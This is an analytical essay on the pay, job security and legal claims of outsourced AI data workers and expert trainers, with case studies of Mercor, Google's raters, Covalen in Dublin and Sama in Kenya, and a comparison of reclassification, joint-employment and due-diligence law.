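Judging by Mercor's own figures, most of its experts seem to earn modest sums from it. The company says it pays out $2 million a day and that about 30,000 people work on the platform each week. If it pays that amount seven days a week, the average person receives about $467 a week, or less than five and a half hours' pay at $86 an hour. Someone who earned the average every week of the year would make about $24,000. That is close to the median in the survey of American data workers, who earned less than a fifth as much per hour.

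Many experts want only a few hours of work. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes a San Francisco doctor who treats children in hospital and spends ten hours a week on AI training. Mercor sets no fixed hours, and she may value this flexibility highly. But others in Dzieza's feature wanted more work than they could get. One project stopped two days after a new recruit joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat. A screenwriter waited five weeks for a project that managers kept telling her was about to start. When tasks did appear, often in the evening, people dropped whatever they were doing to claim some before the tasks ran out.

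Unpaid time lowers experts' real hourly pay, as it does for other data workers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, reports that training and meetings at Outlier were mostly unpaid. At Mercor, software recorded working time to the second, and a television writer switched it off while he read the instructions because he feared being removed for working slowly. A retail specialist's target time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If a task still took her eight hours and she billed only for the final target, her pay per hour worked would have fallen by 56 percent.

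Comparing these rates with normal professional pay also requires counting benefits. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American lawyer earned about $151,000 in 2024, or $73 an hour over a full-time year, and the median software developer about $133,000, or $64 an hour. Benefits add roughly 42 percent to base pay on the estimate given earlier, raising the hourly totals to about $103 and $91. The best-paying platforms for law and software pay more than these totals, at $141 and $110, for each hour of work they can supply. The worst-paying ones, at $20 and $30, pay less than half the hourly wage even before benefits are counted.

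Experts on hourly contracts also get no part of the growth in a company's value, while AI companies' own staff often hold shares. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025, which made its three founders billionaires, as Dzieza notes. At $2 million a day, Mercor would take more than 13 years to pay its experts $10 billion.

### How the two readings fare

In Türkiye, France and Italy, people in skilled occupations or industries lost much less pay than others from working outside the firm, or gained. This contradicts the no-protection reading, under which highly skilled people lose as large a share of their pay as anyone else. On the expert marketplaces, a doctor can earn $180 an hour for grading a model's answers. She is a data worker by Tubaro and colleagues' definition, so her pay contradicts their expectation that all data workers are paid little.

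Their expectation of poor conditions is better supported. Mercor could cancel a project overnight and monitor a lawyer's computer, much as other intermediaries did with ordinary labellers. Skill seems to raise an outside worker's pay rate far more than it improves her job security or her say over the work.

The claim that outside workers earn less than equally skilled employees of the lead firm is harder to judge for experts. Professionals' ordinary salaries show what experts could earn elsewhere, but not what OpenAI would pay the same lawyer as an employee. In outsourcing generally, the claim is well supported for cleaners and guards but doubtful for programmers, because skilled workers show no consistent wage penalty.

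The limited evidence from AI data work is mixed. Google's specialist raters earned about a third less at subcontractors than at GlobalLogic, despite their expertise. But xAI advertised $35 to $65 an hour for its own tutors, which is less than Mercor's average, though the tutors did a different mix of work. Experts outside the firm seem more likely to miss out on shares, benefits and steady hours, if anything, than to earn a lower hourly rate.

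### Is expertise a claim?

Relational inequality theory can explain why some outside workers are well paid. Skill has counted as a source of power in the theory since Avent's 2005 thesis, so a specialist may be able to negotiate higher pay. Her rate may also reflect claims that other people won long before. Medicine and law restrict entry through licences, a form of social closure that benefits existing members of the profession. An AI company that needs a licensed doctor has to compete with hospitals whose pay already reflects that restriction.

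This answer raises the circularity objection again. If low pay shows that an outsider has no recognised claim, and high pay shows that her expertise gave her one, no rate of pay could count against the theory.

It is also unclear whether the experts make claims at all. Many answer a listing with a stated rate, talk to an automated interviewer and never learn who the client is. Outsource Accelerator reports that an academic, Laura Kittel, tried to change her contract with Mercor because she believed one clause gave clients free use of her past and future papers. Mercor says the clause covers only material that people use in a project. When Kittel asked for the change, an AI assistant told her to accept the terms or walk away, and she found nobody she could persuade.

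If a doctor gets $180 an hour without asking for it, what she could earn elsewhere explains the rate more simply than claims-making does, which is a problem for the theory because claims-making is its central mechanism. A relational theorist could reply that doctors argued over their pay in hospitals years ago and that the AI company is copying the result. That may be true, but the doctor's claim would then be on the hospital. She could have no claim on the AI company's profits, as Tubaro and colleagues say, and still be well paid. Their account of what outsiders lack might therefore be right about experts even though their prediction of low pay is wrong.

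To find out, researchers would need to measure experts' claims separately from their pay. They could compare cardiologists in one country who work through the same marketplace for different AI companies. If expertise gives outsiders a claim on the lead firm, cardiologists working for the richest companies should earn more, and the gap should be larger than it is among general labellers. If their rates followed hospital pay and didn't vary with the AI company's profits, skill would be raising their pay only by improving what they could earn elsewhere.

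The theory also predicts that workers in a prestigious profession will earn more than workers in a less prestigious one, even when both groups are equally hard to recruit and equally useful to the client. Equal pay for the two groups would count against the theory.

The strongest evidence against the equal-skill reading would come from a lead firm that shares large rents with its staff and hires some of its contract experts as employees to do the same work. If their total pay, including benefits and stock, didn't rise when they joined, the reading would be false for experts at the kind of company where the theory expects insiders to gain most.

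## Can outsourced data workers win a share of what the lead firm earns?

Tubaro and colleagues argue that externalised workers cannot make claims on the lead firm's profits. If so, lead firms should refuse when outsourced workers demand more, and the workers should win only what the intermediary can afford. Groups of outsourced workers who have openly demanded more provide a more direct test of this argument than doctors and lawyers who train AI models, because those professionals often get high rates without asking for them.

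The best-known attempts are open conflicts, because a lead firm that quietly pays a contractor more gets no press coverage. These conflicts can show that a claim may succeed and what tends to happen next, but not how often claims succeed.

### A raise for Google's raters

The largest pay rise went to Americans who rated answers for Google through the outsourcing company Appen. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that their pay went from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023, after complaints and a campaign that the Alphabet Workers Union supported. Their pay rose 45 percent, though their skills had presumably not changed. American employers were short of staff and raising low wages at the time, so the campaign may not explain the whole increase, but few employers were raising pay by nearly half.

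If Google agreed to pay Appen a higher price to cover the raise, the raters won part of the lead firm's money. If Appen paid for the raise out of its own margin, they won a larger share of what Appen already had. We can't tell which happened without the contract prices.

The raise didn't last long for many of them. In 2024, Google ended the contract, which had supplied about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, and said it was moving the work to new suppliers to improve efficiency. Appen cut costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 direct employees. Nobody knows how many raters lost work. The timing suggests that Google may have been avoiding the higher wage, but lead firms often change suppliers for other reasons. Testing this explanation would require knowing whether Google kept similar suppliers that had not raised pay.

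Raters at GlobalLogic, another of Google's contractors, had less success. According to Outlook Business's *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, they began organising in late 2023 and their group grew to about 60 members. In February 2025, a team leader named Levario circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on employees' online "social spaces", Fortune (2025) reports, and a complaint to labour authorities accused the company of illegally silencing talk about pay. The union said Alphabet should make its suppliers respect workers' legal rights.

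That August, more than 200 of the contractors who evaluated Google's AI products lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025) reports that workers called this retaliation and feared that AI systems would replace them. Unless the group had grown a great deal, many of those laid off probably did not belong to it, which makes retaliation harder to establish. But a company can discourage organising without singling out the organisers. Silva found that Google has generally answered such complaints by saying that its suppliers are the employers. None of the accounts describes a raise at GlobalLogic, which had already begun hiring new raters through subcontractors for lower pay.

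### Strikes near Meta's European headquarters

Tubaro and colleagues had no example of a contractor with an office close to the lead firm. Covalen, which moderates content and trains AI for Meta, is in Dublin, where Meta has its European headquarters. Its workers live in the city and have employment contracts, colleagues and a union. If distance and isolation were the main things keeping outsiders from making claims, Covalen's workers should have done better than most.

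In November 2025, Covalen announced 420 job losses, and it later found other posts for about 100 of those affected. Members of the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) first went on strike on 6 January 2026, as The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) reports. They struck again on 15 and 16 January. In *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026), CWU lists their demands as union recognition, better working conditions and collective bargaining, and complains that Covalen's managers had not seriously engaged with them. Irish law lets employers refuse to bargain with a union, so the workers needed Covalen's consent to negotiate anything.

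They also wanted more redundancy pay. Covalen was offering the legal minimum, which according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ is two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone who had worked there for three years could therefore get at most seven weeks' pay, or €4,200.

The strikers' position soon got worse. In March, Meta said it planned to use more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside suppliers for moderation. In April, Covalen told its staff about 720 more jobs were at risk. More than 300 of its workers belonged to the CWU by then, and over 100 attended a meeting that voted for further strikes, according to The Journal. In May, the workers marched on the headquarters of Meta, the lead firm. Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action* quotes their demand for an end to the "two-tiered treatment"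 of outsourced technology workers.

Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026) reports that by the end of that month Covalen was still offering only the minimum, and that many workers would get nothing because they had been there for less than two years. So the workers had asked both companies, and neither had offered more money.

This outcome fits relational inequality theory, but bargaining power also offers a simple explanation. A strike works by withholding labour the employer needs, and Meta had just announced that it would need less. Meta also planned to cut about 8,000 of its own staff, a tenth of the total, so working directly for Meta did not guarantee job security. A better test of the two-tier complaint would compare the severance Meta and Covalen paid to people with the same length of service.

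### Meta in the Kenyan courts

Workers in Nairobi tried to hold Meta accountable in court. Sama had labelled data for Meta since 2017, and from 2019 it also ran Meta's content moderation hub for Africa. Moderators mostly review users' posts rather than training data, but like Sama's data labellers, they worked for Meta through a contractor.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. His allegations, as summarised by Nothias, a researcher at New York University, include human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. A second group sued in March 2023 and grew from 43 people to more than 180. They said Sama had dismissed them for organising a union and that Majorel, the contractor that took over the moderation work, then refused to hire them. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama.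 If that is true, the lead firm took part in social closure against people it said it did not employ.

Meta replied that it was not the moderators' employer and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A Kenyan judge rejected the argument about jurisdiction in April 2023. The Court of Appeal also rejected it in September 2024, so both cases could go to trial, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. These rulings established that outsourced workers could bring a claim against the lead firm, but did not decide whether Meta owed them anything. In February 2026 the court again postponed its ruling in the larger case, Tech-ish reports.

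In May 2023, after the moderators had picketed Sama's offices, a court ordered the company to pay April salaries it had withheld from some of them (Njanja 2023, *Meta content review partner Sama told by court to pay moderator*). This was a success, but the moderators recovered only ordinary wages, and from the intermediary. Settlement talks that included Meta collapsed that October (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter 2023, *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says*).

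The government then proposed a clause in a business bill under which an outsourcing company "shall be responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the contract of service. The company would not be able to defend itself by saying that someone else had benefited from the work, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. Representatives of moderators and data labellers campaigned against the bill in August 2025.

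Parliament approved the changes in August 2026. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) concludes that the changes in effect free Meta, and any other company that outsources work to Kenya, from legal responsibility. The wording TechCabal quotes is narrower. It stops a contractor from passing the blame to its client, but does not explicitly bar workers from suing the client too. Much would depend on whether judges read the law as making the contractor solely responsible.

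A contractor can also run out of money. Meta ended its remaining contract with Sama in the spring of 2026, and Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. In November, Sama told creditors in a letter that it was winding down and selling its assets. Perrigo (2026) reviewed the letter for *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. A worker who wins a case against a company in liquidation has to compete with its other creditors for whatever is left.

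The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, has called for compensation and closer regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports its argument that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while another company benefits from their work. Some workers are still pursuing Meta as well. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes another suit against Meta and the contractor, seeking an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings per person.

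Outside pressure has sometimes changed what intermediaries do. Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on their working conditions, gave Sama no points after its first assessment in 2023. Sama then worked with the assessors and supplied more evidence for a follow-up (Fairwork, 2025). Appen told SOMO that it had introduced new rates so that all its workers would earn at least the equivalent of their local minimum wage. This is more concrete than Sama's response, but it is the company's own account. Sama lost Meta's business a few months after the follow-up, so many of its workers had little time to benefit from any improvement.

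### Three ways to make someone responsible

Workers and their lawyers have three main legal routes, and each makes a different company responsible.

| Route | Boundary it addresses | Who becomes responsible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification | Between self-employment and employment | The intermediary | The lead firm's profits |
| Joint employment | Between the lead firm and the intermediary's staff | The lead firm and the intermediary together | Workers over whom the lead firm has little control |
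| Due diligence | Along the supply chain, including abroad | The lead firm, for preventing harm | A right to any particular wage |

Under reclassification, workers whom a company has treated as independent contractors become its employees. Workers in the United States have sought this in suits against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, alleging that the companies misclassified workers and so underpaid them. The suits target the intermediaries, though a lead firm may end up paying if its intermediary raises prices.

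Reclassification as employees could bring a large gain to workers whose skills don't earn them high pay. Suppose a contractor in California earns $435 a week, at $15 for each of 29 paid hours, and spends eight more hours waiting for tasks. If a court made her an employee and counted the waiting as work, California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90 would entitle her to $625, or 44 percent more. A lawyer who earns $86 an hour through Mercor would gain much less from a minimum wage and would benefit mainly from overtime rules, payroll contributions and protection against dismissal.

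The European Union's Platform Work Directive makes such cases easier to win. When the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. The directive covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. A freelancer who labels images at home in France could therefore use it, but someone doing the same task for the same platform in Venezuela could not.

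allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that Kenya's bill would also widen the definition of an employee to cover remote workers in outsourcing and computer services, many of whom lack the appointment letter or fixed workplace that the existing law assumes. The bill's two main changes for data workers would thus give more of them an employer and make that employer responsible for their claims. This is close to the outcome Tubaro and colleagues warn about, in which workers gain a contract but no claim on the lead firm.

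The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, has drafted a convention on platform work and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. The convention could set minimum standards for platform workers outside Europe, but it would bind only countries that ratify it, and they would have to enforce it through their own laws.

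In relational inequality theory, outsourced workers lack a claim on the lead firm's earnings, and joint employment comes closest to giving them one. Under joint employment, the lead firm and the intermediary both count as the worker's employers, usually because both control the work. In Texas, a team of 58 Cognizant staff who worked on Google's YouTube Music voted unanimously for a union in 2023, asking for better pay and benefits and a more flexible policy on returning to the office. The US National Labor Relations Board found that Google and Cognizant were joint employers and ordered Google to bargain with the workers. Google refused and challenged the decision in court.

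The team never got to negotiate. Fortune (2024) reports that in early 2024, some of them were asking Austin's city council for support when a colleague interrupted to say that they had all just lost their jobs. An appeals court later dismissed the legal dispute as moot because Google's contract with Cognizant had ended. An official body had recognised the workers' claim on Google, the lead firm, but they got nothing from it because Google could end the contract before they could enforce the claim.

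Joint employment law also gives lead firms a reason to avoid setting pay for their contractors' staff. TechEquity found that managers at technology companies often direct contract workers' daily tasks, so a company that also set those workers' minimum wage would give a court more evidence of control. In April 2024, Google dropped its rule that American suppliers pay at least $15 an hour, and said that it was not the joint employer of their staff. A legal test meant to help outsourced workers claim more may therefore have caused some of them to lose a minimum wage that the lead firm had set voluntarily.

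Due diligence laws avoid this problem because they apply regardless of who employs the worker. They require large companies to look for serious risks to people in their operations and supply chains, and to act on what they find. France passed the first broad law of this kind in 2017. It applies to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, and people who suffer harm can sue if a company neglects its duty. The start-up that used workers in Madagascar to watch shop cameras had about 50 employees, too few for the law to apply. The law also doesn't cover most American AI companies, because their headquarters are outside France.

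Silva notes that the EU's wider directive on due diligence will cover the largest technology companies, even though lawmakers have weakened it. After the changes agreed in December 2025, it applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Companies have until July 2029 to comply. Lawmakers also removed a common European rule on when victims can claim damages, so a data worker's chance of compensation will depend on national law.

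Identifying risks to workers does not by itself raise their pay. Silva reports that Microsoft assessed its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions among the risks to data workers. Outsiders can't easily check what Microsoft did next. Amazon screens the labelling companies in its online marketplace for security and confidentiality agreements, but Silva found no indication that it screens them for working conditions. A due diligence duty would come closer to giving workers a share of lead firms' profits if it required those firms to pay suppliers enough to cover decent wages.

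### Would liability cost workers their jobs?

Employers and some governments argue that making lead firms responsible will hurt the workers it is meant to help. A client that fears lawsuits can hire a contractor in another country or automate the work. Kenya's president, William Ruto, used this argument in December 2024 when he promised outsourcing companies that nobody would take them to court again. KICTANet's *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits* reports that he said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its legal troubles. Lawyers who spoke to TechCabal thought even the bill's rules for contractors might deter outsourcing companies.

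Sama's liquidation is the strongest evidence for this view, because the company blamed the lawsuits. Legal costs and the prospect of a large judgment could well discourage clients and investors. But Sama had also lost Meta's business seven months before the liquidation, and a failing company may prefer to blame the people suing it. Meta had kept buying data labelling from Sama for almost four years after Motaung sued them both, so the lawsuits did not drive Meta away quickly.

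Meta also had a more immediate reason to leave. Journalists had reported that Sama's staff in Nairobi were labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of which showed people in bathrooms and the details on bank cards. HapaKenya (2026) links the end of the contract to both this scandal and the legal disputes. Meta may have acted for both reasons, which are hard to separate.

Lead firms also drop suppliers when no court has threatened to hold them liable. Meta's cuts in Dublin followed its plan to use more AI. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, a month after *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the planned closure. When Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, Google decided to cut ties with Scale, reportedly to protect its plans from a competitor. Google had supplied about a fifth of Scale's revenue.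 A month later, Scale announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors.

Jobs in data work are therefore insecure whether or not workers make claims. That weakens the argument that staying quiet would protect them, but it doesn't refute the claim that liability makes job losses more likely. To test that claim, we would need to know how often lead firms drop contractors whose workers have sued them, compared with similar contractors whose workers have not. We can't estimate that difference from four or five well-known disputes.

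The size of the liability probably matters too. If annotation is as small a part of a project's cost as it was for the French start-ups, a lead firm could afford a substantial raise and would have little reason to leave. Damages for psychological injury are harder to predict than a raise and could be many times a worker's annual pay. A lead firm might therefore accept higher wages but still avoid a country where it could face claims of that size.

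Any one country has reason to be cautious about making lead firms liable, because the first to do so may lose work to its neighbours. Mexico's ban on outsourcing did not clearly reduce total factory employment, but labelling contracts are easier to move than factories. Intermediaries are also easy to replace. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 of them, and that a single client could supply as much as 48 percent of an intermediary's revenue.

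A due diligence law in the lead firm's own market is less exposed to that threat. Meta would have the same duties in Europe whether its labellers were in Kenya, Uganda or the Philippines, so it could not escape them by moving the contract. It could still automate the work, and may have one more reason to do so if it finds its supply chain hard to monitor.
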